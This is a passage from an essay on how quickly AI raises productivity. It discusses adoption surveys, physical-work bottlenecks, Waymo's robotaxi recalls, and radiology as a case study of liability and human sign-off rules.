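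| US businesses in Ramp's data | Any payment for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| US firms whose executives answered | Any of a list of AI technologies | November 2025 | 78% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| US workers | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |

Differences in the questions explain part of the spread. The executives chose from a list that included text generation, image creation and robotics, and lists remind people of things they would otherwise forget. The Census Bureau asks a single question about the past two weeks, and most of the businesses it counts are very small.

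None of these figures measures how much work AI does. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that people use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what a person got done in that time, that person would get about 4 percent more done in a 40-hour week.

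The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published in October 2026, reports that 89 percent of organisations use AI somewhere, but only one in four has changed how it works to get the most from AI. Fewer than half have got beyond pilot projects. The British technology company that commissioned the research may benefit if firms decide they need to invest more.

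### What executives say has changed

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran the surveys in most of the countries, which helped ensure that respondents really were executives. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but more than 90 percent of executives said it had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89 percent said it had not affected sales per employee. The average productivity gain over those three years was 0.29 percent.

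The same executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with productivity 1.4 percent higher and employment 0.7 percent lower. American executives expected productivity to rise by about 2.3 percent and employment to fall by 1.2 percent.

These averages may understate the effect of a few very successful firms. Executives chose from five answers, and the highest was a gain of more than 5 percent, which the researchers counted as 7.5 percent, so even a firm that had doubled its output per worker would count as 7.5 percent. That would not change the finding that nearly nine in ten saw no effect.

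Finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues reported more progress, saying on average that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. When the researchers calculated the gain from the changes in revenue and employment that the finance chiefs attributed to AI, they got about 0.8 percent in high-skill services such as finance, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The researchers think revenue will catch up later, but the saved time may never become revenue, as in the bakery that saves a third of a job and keeps all five bakers.

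Accounts from inside firms fit both explanations. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes a dinner at which one human resources executive recalled inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what it had bought. Others said they might need to redesign entire workflows. In its filing to go public, even Anthropic, which profits from fast adoption, named the "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth. Companies list many risks in such filings, so Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence than the surveys.

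### What the national figures can show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, although firms' use of AI has been growing quickly. HRD America reported in December that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November and that payrolls had fallen by 6,000 jobs.

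A small national productivity gain from AI can come from large gains in a few working hours or small gains in many. Suppose AI has raised the economy's output per hour by 0.5 percent so far. Firms may have reorganised 5 percent of all working hours around AI and made them 10 percent more productive. In that case diffusion is slow and most of the gain is still to come, since output would rise by 5 percent if AI reached half of all hours. Alternatively, people may already use AI in half of all working hours and be 1 percent more productive in those hours. In that case AI has already spread widely, and reaching every remaining hour would add only another 0.5 percent.

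A gain of half a percent is also hard to detect. The executives' estimate of 0.29 percent over three years is about 0.1 percentage points a year, far too little to notice in a growth rate of 2.1 percent. The finance chiefs' revenue-based gains, at 0.4 to 0.8 percent in one year, would be easier to detect, but only if economists knew how fast productivity would have grown without AI.

The business cycle adds more uncertainty. Frey contrasts headline productivity growth of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 with growth of only 0.2 percent in a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. He takes the gap as a sign that AI has done little. But the 1.8 percent is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, while the 0.2 percent is growth over a full year. Low adjusted growth would also be consistent with the J-curve while firms are still reorganising.

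Employment figures have a similar problem. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) matched Danish firms' answers about AI to monthly payroll records and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11 percent further below trend than at firms that had not adopted it. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and it came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment at these firms was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations.

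Yet national employment barely changed, because the shrinking firms employ too few people to affect the total much. Denmark could therefore have low unemployment even if AI had a substantial effect on the firms that adopted it. The method can't rule out that early adopters were about to slow their hiring for other reasons.

The Danish result may also explain why so few American firms report that AI has changed their employment. Tabarrok notes that in a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased employment and 2.0 percent said it had reduced it. A manager who leaves a vacancy open because the rest of the team now uses AI may well answer "no change". Most of the firms also did not use AI, so the overall percentages are a poor guide to its effect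 on those that did.

Records that follow firms for several years after they adopt AI are more useful than national totals for judging whether AI's effects are small or mainly delayed by integration. If integration is the main delay, early adopters should pull further ahead each year as they finish reorganising. If the effects are small, their advantage should stay small.

### Consumers and new firms

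AI has spread quickly where it needs no integration. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports a Census survey from June 2025 in which 57 percent of adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The most common use was looking for information, and only 4.5 percent had used AI instead of hiring a person. People find the tools easy to use, so it is less likely that firms are slow to adopt AI because their staff find it too difficult. But asking a chatbot a question doesn't require access to anyone's records or a change in anyone else's job.

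Software development is probably the best example of work that firms have already adapted to AI. The Productivity Institute reports that developers using AI coding tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30 percent more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. By Amdahl's law, those figures imply that writing code used to take about 35 percent of the time for a release. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise to at most about 53 percent above their pre-AI level unless testing and launching also got faster. The estimate is rough, since each release may now contain more, just as Gustafson's engineers ran bigger simulations. It also assumes that AI won't help with testing, where it could save a lot of time.

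New firms are the strongest reason to think that integration will delay AI less than it delayed electricity, because they have no old processes to dismantle. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms were more likely to use AI, and McElheran and colleagues found that younger manufacturers lost less from adopting it. In the October Census data, firms with one to four employees used AI slightly more (23.3 percent) than firms with five to nine (21.1 percent), although larger firms usually adopt technology first. Americans have also been starting businesses much faster than before the pandemic, but that boom began in 2021, before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it.

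If new firms work better with AI, an industry can change without its existing firms reorganising. The speed of that change then depends on how quickly new firms take customers from existing ones. New firms that started with 1 percent of sales and doubled their share every year would have 32 percent after five years.

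## Physical work as a bottleneck

A new firm has no old records system to connect, but if it fits kitchens or delivers furniture, it still needs someone to do the lifting. Robots have improved more slowly than chatbots, and the usual explanation comes from the 1988 book *Mind Children*, where the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving around was hard and perhaps impossible for them. Moravec's paradox is the claim that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

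### Why manual tasks are hard for machines

Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to get better at seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seems hard only because people have not yet mastered it.

Engineers tend to give more practical reasons, starting with a lack of data. Language models learned from an enormous stock of text, but nobody has a comparable record of manual work. Karvonen, who has worked as both a machinist and an AI researcher, points out in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* that programmers and lawyers leave behind code and contracts, but machinists rarely write down what they know because showing an apprentice is quicker.

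Contact forces make the data shortage worse. A video of someone tightening a bolt doesn't record how hard they are pushing. A long, thin piece of brass bends away from the cutting tool or vibrates against it, so a plan that looks right can ruin the part. Simulators can produce practice data, but they never match reality exactly, and many manufacturing processes have no good simulator.

Mistakes in physical work are also expensive. A programmer can rerun faulty code a second later, but Karvonen did thousands of dollars of damage while learning to machine parts, and he says one error can cost hundreds of thousands. Some mistakes, such as badly applied waterproofing that lets rot form behind it, take years to show, so the learner gets no useful feedback at the time.

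Some economists also consider how much computing automation requires. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of cognitive work. In his example, AI can take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92, and workers receive about half of all income between those dates. But the 92-year figure depends on a unit error. The paper gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² operations per second, then uses the same number as the capacity per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so correcting the error cuts the wait for the physical task to about six years. The example also covers only about 500,000 workers, and a larger workforce would lengthen the wait again. The amount of computing required is therefore, on its own, a weak reason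 to expect humans to keep doing physical work.

Moravec's paradox may be partly an illusion. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested it and that AI researchers notice only the tasks that fit. They overlook tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and few serious researchers work on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The tasks left over then seem to confirm the paradox. The essay also points out that computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until 2012 or 2013, when deep learning quickly made it much easier. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so the paradox is a poor guide to how long machines will keep struggling with the tasks that are hard for them today.

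### Which tasks firms automate first

Jones and Tonetti use Moravec's paradox to work out how much past automation contributed to growth. Their calculation depends on which tasks firms automate first, and they assume that the next tasks to be automated use, on average, at least as much labour as the typical task that people still do.

When tasks are essential, people spend more time on the ones they are bad at. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, if people are half as productive at one task as at another that is equally important, the first takes about 62 percent more labour. If machines can easily do the tasks that people find hard, firms will automate those first. People will keep the tasks they do well, such as clearing tables, which limit output less at first but more as everything else speeds up.

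This prediction holds even if the paradox is only partly true, because a firm compares the machine with the person. If machine ability were unrelated to human ability, machines would still, on average, have their biggest advantage where people are worst. The assumption fails only if machines struggle with hard tasks at least as much as people do. Jones and Tonetti leave testing that to later research.

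### What happens to wages

If AI takes over office work first, many office workers will have to look for physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model this by splitting the economy into an "intelligence" sector, which covers all work that a person could do remotely, and a "physical" sector, which covers all work that needs a person or machine on site. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though both take a lot of thought.

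Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital. AI replaces workers easily in the intelligence sector, while machines replace them much less easily in the physical sector. Prices are the main reason for treating the sectors differently. The average industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Kording and Marinescu estimate that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, so the same fivefold fall takes about 14 months.

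Automating more of the intelligence sector affects wages in two opposite ways. Cheap AI makes physical workers more valuable. For example, a restaurant gets more out of its cooks when AI handles the marketing and food orders. But automation also moves workers into the physical sector, where more people have to share the same kitchens and vans, and this pushes pay down. In the baseline model, wages rise only if output grows by a larger percentage than the share of workers in physical jobs does. If that share rises from 30 to 33 percent, a 10 percent increase, output has to rise by more than 10 percent.

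The result depends heavily on how easily customers can replace physical goods and services with virtual ones. The table shows results from the model's equations at the baseline settings, with AI doing every intelligence task and the amounts of AI and physical equipment held fixed.

| σ between physical and intelligence output | Output, as a multiple of its level before automation | Change in wages |
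|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | +27% |
| 0.6 (baseline) | 5.8 | +7% |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | −37% |

When a video call is a good replacement for a visit, customers switch to the cheap virtual service and need fewer people to make visits. The economy produces more, but workers earn less. In the baseline case, wages rise and then fall back to slightly above where they started. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, an essay for the AI newsletter Transformer, Körding and Marinescu therefore suggest that governments might want to keep some in-person work hard to replace, which would protect wages but reduce output.

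Kording and Marinescu chose the weights on each sector's output and on physical capital to produce a curve in which wages rise and then fall, so the figures in the table are not forecasts. With a larger weight on physical output, wages never fall. Nobody has measured σ between the two sectors, so Kording and Marinescu took the value of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in manufacturing. School closures during the pandemic suggest that σ is low in education at least, since pupils in districts that taught remotely did significantly worse.

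The fall in wages also depends on the stock of AI staying fixed. If automation takes five years and the stock of AI doubles every two years or faster, wages at σ = 0.6 never fall, but they level off because the physical side limits output. At σ = 1.33, wages drop before automation is complete and then grow slowly without limit. Doubling physical equipment also raises wages. One reader of the Transformer essay objected that the model ignores the possibility that AI could design better robots, which would remove the physical limit.

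### The forecasts for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented attempt to automate a physical task. Driving is also one of the simpler physical tasks mechanically, because motors already control a car's steering and brakes, and a good driver keeps the car from touching anything. The difficulty is in judging what is on the road.

In the 2010s, forecasts for self-driving cars were far too early. In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be riding in them within five years. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the following year.

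Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, eight years after Brin's forecast and only in part of the Phoenix area. Ford closed Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in 2022. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Brin had good reason for optimism, since Google's cars had already driven on public roads for several years with someone ready to take over. But without that person, the car itself has to handle situations that come up once in a hundred thousand trips.

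### What held the cars back

SFist (2026) reports that Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. If they misread just one zone in 100,000, that would be one mistake every ten days. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that may enter freeway construction zones at speed because they fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts this as Waymo's sixth recall. Earlier ones covered flooded roads, stopped school buses, and low-speed collisions with chains, gates and utility poles. A human driver would recognise most of these at once, but the software had to be trained or programmed to recognise each.

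The first fix for a physical failure is often to avoid the conditions that caused it. After a Waymo car drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio in April 2026, the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles before it had a finished remedy, according to Quartz (2026). The temporary remedy, according to NHTSA, was an updated map and tighter limits on driving in bad weather. That keeps passengers safe, but a taxi service that stops when it rains hard needs human drivers for those hours.

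Driverless cars also still depend on people. SFist describes a passenger's video in which a remote operator took over the car shortly before an alarming ride. If staff have to step in often, the company has moved part of the driver's job to an office rather than automating it.

Waymo also has to enter each city separately. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an approach that starts on closed courses and moves to phased tests on public roads. According to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, going from mapping a city to selling rides can take only months, but it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Waymo is already preparing its service in Toronto and hopes to carry its first riders there in 2028.

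Regulators can also withdraw permission. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11 because earlier fixes had not stopped its cars from entering construction zones. The order applies only in California, but Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere, having already paused freeway rides once that year. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has set no date for its return.

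### Scale and safety in late 2026

Waymo gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 in March 2026, according to Oh. In November a spokesperson still said "over half a million", but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates 550,000 to 700,000. It notes that driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million a week in the second quarter to 6 million in late November. Waymo has about 4,500 cars and operates in 15 metropolitan areas.

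Even the industry leader's recent forecasts have been too optimistic. In December, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, which it will almost certainly miss. In February, Waymo (2026) planned to lay the groundwork in more than 20 additional cities during the year. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's 6 million miles a week are about one ten-thousandth of that.

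The safety record is much better than the list of recalls suggests. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same five metropolitan areas, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries. The first figure implies about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025. The company did this analysis itself, and its cars avoid some bad weather, which makes them look safer if the human figures include driving in that weather. But the weather alone is unlikely to explain an 82 percent difference. There is roughly one death for every 80 million miles of American driving, so 270 million miles is too few to compare deaths reliably.

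California restricted self-driving cars for repeatedly making an unusual mistake, even though the cars are probably safer than the average driver. Deciding who pays when such a mistake hurts someone is another obstacle. But most of the delay in automating driving came from the AI, since carmakers had solved the mechanical problems long before. Better AI should therefore help a lot with driving, but it may help less with work limited by equipment or time.

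### Robots at work and on show

Factories have used industrial robots for decades, mostly to repeat the same movement in a space arranged around them. General-purpose robots that can walk into an ordinary workplace attract more attention, but demonstrations are weak evidence of whether customers will pay for them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2025 that the "ChatGPT moment" for general robotics was "just around the corner." A year later he said it was "nearly here," as The Irish Times' *Don't hold your breath for robots' ChatGPT moment* points out.

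Robots that work can still be uneconomic. Kroger, an American supermarket chain, had eight robotic warehouses that picked and dispatched customers' orders. In November 2025 it announced that it would close three of them and rely more on Instacart and DoorDash, whose apps send self-employed people to do the shopping. The warehouses needed expensive equipment and a steady flow of orders to pay for it. Planning one can take three years, so a firm that overestimates demand finds out too late. The industrial bakery has the same problem of minimum viable scale, but with far less money at stake. Similar warehouses seem to make more sense in densely populated Britain, and Picnic, a Dutch online grocer, has also made progress with them.

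Automation can also spread without a major new robot. Like many chains, Walmart has invested in automation further up its supply chain. Its yearly revenue has grown by more than $150 billion in five years while its workforce has shrunk slightly. Some of that growth comes from higher prices, so it overstates the increase in goods handled per worker.

Humanoid robots could avoid Kroger's problem, because a firm could buy a few at a time and put them in buildings designed for people. They would still need to be safe around staff, since a heavy machine, unlike a chatbot, can break someone's arm by mistake. Battery life is another limit. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot runs for about 90 minutes on a charge, while warehouse staff often work ten-hour shifts. If recharging took as long as running, a firm would need two robots to keep one working.

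Homes are harder for robots than warehouses because every home is different and people don't rearrange them for robots. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid robot for household chores, at $20,000. 1X planned to have its staff steer Neo remotely through jobs it had not learned, so early customers would be paying partly for human labor. Customer orders are better evidence of demand than a video of a robot folding shirts, but they don't show that the robot can do the chores unaided.

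### Planning a brass part

AI models can fail at physical work in the planning stage. In April 2025, Karvonen asked leading models for a detailed plan to make a small brass part on a lathe and a milling machine, a routine job for a machinist in a prototype workshop. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not describe the part correctly from its image. They missed holes and flat surfaces, or invented features.

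Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features on about one attempt in four, but its plans still failed. It usually suggested clamping one end of the part and later turning the clamp to drill a hole in the spot the clamp covered. It also ignored the risk that such a thin part would bend. When Karvonen asked about vibration, the model suggested supporting the far end, a textbook remedy that can make a thin brass part bow. A machinist might instead start with a bar four times as thick and cut to the final width in one deep pass, so that the solid bar supports the part. This technique contradicts the usual advice, and machinists learn it from each other.

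Those models are more than a year and a half old and their replacements are far more capable, so the test is weak evidence of what AI can do today. It also covered only a written plan, which is the easiest part of the job. The problems Karvonen blames for the failures may remain after models stop making these particular mistakes, but he is unsure about that too. He thinks automated AI researchers might find ways to learn from much less data, and software can already simulate most of this kind of machining accurately. If the gap he describes between office work and manual work persists, he expects countries with a large industrial base, such as China, to gain an advantage.

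### When the physical step is a trial

Neither better robots nor better plans can remove one bottleneck in drug development, the time it takes to see whether a drug works in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. In September 2026 the company announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test that usually comes before a regulator decides on a drug. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Lung scarring develops slowly, so doctors have to wait to see whether the drug slows it.

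Suppose a drug takes ten years from the first idea to approval, and testing in people takes six of them. AI that did the other four years' work instantly would shorten the process by 40 percent, making it at most 1.67 times as fast by Amdahl's law. Körding and Marinescu make the same point, describing trials in people as a resource that grows very slowly.

AI can still make each trial more useful. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI chose drugs well enough to raise that to two in ten, the same number of patients and doctors would produce twice as many new medicines. AI could also help researchers find suitable patients sooner. Trials therefore limit how quickly a drug can reach the market much more firmly than they limit how many drugs succeed. A few successful AI-designed drugs would not be enough to show how much the success rate has improved.

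### AI directing human hands

AI may be able to relieve a shortage of physical skill without robots. It could watch a beginner work through a phone or headset and provide an experienced tradesperson's knowledge, such as which valve to close or which wire to test. Satellite navigation has already done this for taxi drivers, who no longer need to memorise a city. Kroger's switch to app-based shoppers is similar in a small way, since software tells people what to fetch.

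Jones and Tonetti's formula gives an idea of how much AI guidance could raise output when freed office workers move into physical jobs. At σ = 0.3, the gain in output rises from 39 to 48 percent if they are fully productive in their new jobs instead of half as productive as the people already there. Perfect instructions from the first day would therefore add 9 points, less than the 20 points from having the extra workers at all. The rest of the limit comes from the vans, tools and buildings, which AI guidance does not increase.

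The effect could be larger in a trade that is short of skilled people. Suppose a town has ten plumbers, and AI lets 20 beginners do the same jobs at half the speed. The town can then get twice as much plumbing done, even though no single job goes faster. The plumbers' pay would probably fall, as inventory clerks' pay did when software took over the part of their work that required training.

Whether AI can guide a beginner through physical work depends on what kind of knowledge the job needs. A beginner can follow an instruction to close the left-hand valve, but nobody learns to stitch a wound well just from being told how. An AI's errors are also more dangerous when the person following its advice can't recognise them. An experienced machinist would have rejected Gemini's plan to drill through the clamp, but a beginner might have tried it and broken the machine. A beginner might do well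 with an AI that could see the clamp through a camera, so the mistakes AI made in 2025 are not strong evidence against the idea. Controlled trials could settle much of this by comparing the speed, errors and accidents of beginners using AI guidance on repairs with those of trained workers.

For now, AI guidance seems most useful for work that is mostly diagnosis, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, such as fixing a dishwasher. It is less useful for roofing, where the work is mainly lifting and fastening and a fall can kill. AI that directs people can therefore relieve part of the physical bottleneck before robots are ready, but it helps much more with a shortage of knowledge than with a shortage of workers or equipment.

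## Liability and the requirement for human sign-off

If a beginner follows an AI's instructions and floods a customer's kitchen, someone has to pay for the repairs. People often use "the liability problem" to mean both this and every other legal reason to keep a person in charge. Four separate barriers can stop a firm from letting AI decide on its own, and removing one may leave the other three in place.

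| Barrier | Who controls it | In American radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Liability: who pays for harm | Courts and legislatures | A patient with a missed cancer can sue the doctor and the hospital |
| Licensing: who may decide | Regulators and professional boards | The FDA clears most software only as an aid to a licensed doctor |
| Insurance: who will cover the risk | Insurers | Many malpractice contracts cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed |
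| Payment: who pays for the decision | Health insurers and public programmes | Medicare and Medicaid pay only if a licensed doctor does the final read |

A hospital couldn't bill Medicare for a scan that only an AI had read, even if the software company promised to pay for every mistake the AI made.

### What a signature costs

A sign-off rule requires a person to approve an AI's decision before it takes effect. Suppose a case takes a professional ten minutes, and AI instantly does everything except a three-minute sign-off. The professional can then handle at most about 3.3 times as many cases. If only one case in five needed sign-off, the average human time would fall to 0.6 minutes per case and the limit would rise to about 17. If every case still needed sign-off but each took only 30 seconds, the limit would be 20, but someone who spends 30 seconds on a ten-minute case probably isn't checking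 much. Sign-off rules usually specify who must approve a decision but not how long they must spend on it.

Liability also limits adoption. Suppose AI saves a hospital $20 per case, but the hospital has to pay $500,000 each time the AI harms a patient. The hospital then saves money overall only if the AI causes harm in fewer than 1 in 25,000 cases (20/500,000).

This calculation assumes that doctors never make mistakes. Suppose instead that doctors cause the same harm once in 10,000 cases, and that the hospital pays its insurer $50 a case to cover it. If the insurer covers AI on the same terms, with a premium that matches its risk, replacing the doctor saves both the $20 and the $50. AI is then worth using if it causes harm in fewer than about 1 in 7,100 cases, so it could be somewhat worse than the doctors and still save money.

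An insurance exclusion can keep a hospital from using an AI that is safer than the doctors it would replace. If the insurer excludes AI but doesn't lower the hospital's premium, the threshold goes back to 1 in 25,000. An AI that harmed one patient in 15,000 would harm a third fewer patients than the doctors do, yet the hospital would lose about $13 on every case the AI handled. If the insurer covered the AI on the same terms as the doctors, the hospital would gain about $37 per case.

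Insurance also matters because the losses are rare but large. A clinic that uses this AI on 2,000 patients a year would save $40,000 a year and face a $500,000 claim about once every seven or eight years, possibly in the first. Insurers normally handle such losses by pooling many independent risks. But copies of an AI system share their defects, so one bad update could harm patients in hundreds of clinics in the same week.

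### Radiology since 2016

At a machine learning conference in Toronto, Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Hinton compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from the advice to stop training radiologists.

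Following the advice would have worsened the existing shortage of radiologists in the United States. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, and American programmes offered 1,208 places in 2025. At that rate, five years without new trainees would have meant about 6,000 fewer radiologists.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Mousa's 2025 article in Works in Progress gives an earlier figure of $520,000, which was 48 percent above the 2015 level. If the surveys are comparable, pay has risen by more than 60 percent in a decade, while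 consumer prices rose by about a third. In May 2026, employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

Mousa's first explanation was that AI covered too few cases. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer accounted for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of the scans. Among models approved in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from only one hospital. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so products on sale lag behind the best available AI.

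Newer systems that draft whole reports weaken this explanation, but most of the AI that radiologists use today does less. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* describes radiologists using AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who used to read 150 to 200 studies a night, co-founded a company whose software writes the conclusions of reports. He says it saves close to an hour a shift, which would be about 10 percent of a ten-hour shift.

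Some hospital executives think AI could already do more. *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a blog post from Chang's company, Rad AI, quotes David Lubarsky, who runs a New York hospital network. He said that for low-risk patients with an essentially negative scan, AI reads the scan correctly 99.97 percent of the time, as well as a radiologist does. Taken literally, the figure covers only patients with nothing wrong, so it measures how rarely AI raises a false alarm, not how often it misses a cancer. A missed cancer is the mistake more likely to lead to a lawsuit.

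Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and radiologists are often sued, so insurers have good reason to want a doctor to sign radiology reports.

The payment rule gives hospitals another reason to keep the doctor. A hospital that let AI sign reports alone would save the radiologist's time but lose Medicare's fee. Autonomous AI could also change what radiologists earn before anyone loses a job. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026), the breast imaging specialist Wendie Berg points to the combination of autonomous AI and a recent move towards paying breast radiologists by relative value units, which reflect the work in each service. AI could, for example, take the quick, normal mammograms and leave doctors with the slow ones, so they would earn fewer units an hour unless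 someone changed the scale.

Rising demand has absorbed much of the time that technology saved. When hospitals went digital in the early 2000s, the median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients discharged from emergency departments. Doctors also began routinely ordering whole-body CT scans, which they had once reserved for exceptional trauma cases. Between 2018 and early 2025, radiology caseloads grew by another 25 percent, partly because Americans are getting older.

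More scans also need more people to take them. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, the staff who position patients and run the scanners. That is roughly 600 fewer than would be normal for a labour market of its size, and employers made about one hire for every four job postings over the past year. O'Donnell and Jones both run training programmes for these jobs, so they have an interest in the shortage, but their figures come from a labour market data company. Even free and perfect reading of scans would not fill this gap.

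Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he still thinks he was right about the direction and wrong about the speed. That is a fair account of his prediction if it is judged by benchmark tests, but his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong under any interpretation.

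Radiology is weaker evidence that legal barriers hold back automation than people often assume. For most of the decade, no AI could read the full range of scans a radiologist sees in a day, so hospitals would have kept their radiologists even if the law had not required them. Legal barriers become the main limit only once AI can do most of the work.

### Do people catch AI's mistakes?

A sign-off rule protects patients only if the person who signs notices the errors. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, 20 breast screening specialists read mammograms with prompts from a computer, and another group read the same films without them. The group with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the group without them found 68 percent. The gap was largest where the software had missed the cancer, and many doctors seemed to assume that a film without a prompt was clean. A 2011 review found that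 clinicians given incorrect computer advice were 26 percent more likely to make a wrong decision than those given no advice.

That software was primitive, but better AI doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting its errors. In a German experiment published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45 percent of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. These results may not carry over to practice, because the radiologists rated test images, and Mousa cites a study of 27 mammographers that found essentially no link between their accuracy on test films and on real ones.

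Doctors can avoid being swayed by the AI's answer if they read the scan first, but then the AI saves them no reading time. The ways of signing off that best protect patients therefore tend to save the least work.

A Swedish trial suggests that a sign-off rule need not prevent large savings in labor. It assigned about 106,000 women to either standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or a system in which AI estimated the risk first. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones. The AI-supported group had 29 percent more cancers detected and 44 percent fewer readings, and a radiologist still looked at every image. But American clinics usually have one radiologist read each mammogram, so the same design would save no readings there.

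Checking also takes skill, which people may lose. Wu argues that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong. Polish researchers reported in 2025 that, after hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopy, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before. The study wasn't randomised, so something other than the AI may explain part of the decline.

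The value of a human check depends on how often the AI errs and how many errors the checker catches. If a radiologist earns $571,000 for a 2,000-hour year, a three-minute check costs about $14. If AI causes a $500,000 harm once in 15,000 cases, the average cost is $33 a case, so the check pays for itself if it prevents at least 43 percent of the harms. At one harm in 50,000 cases, the average cost is $10, and even a perfect check would cost more than it saved. These sums count only wages and compensation for harm, and many patients would want a doctor to look anyway.

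### Who pays under European law

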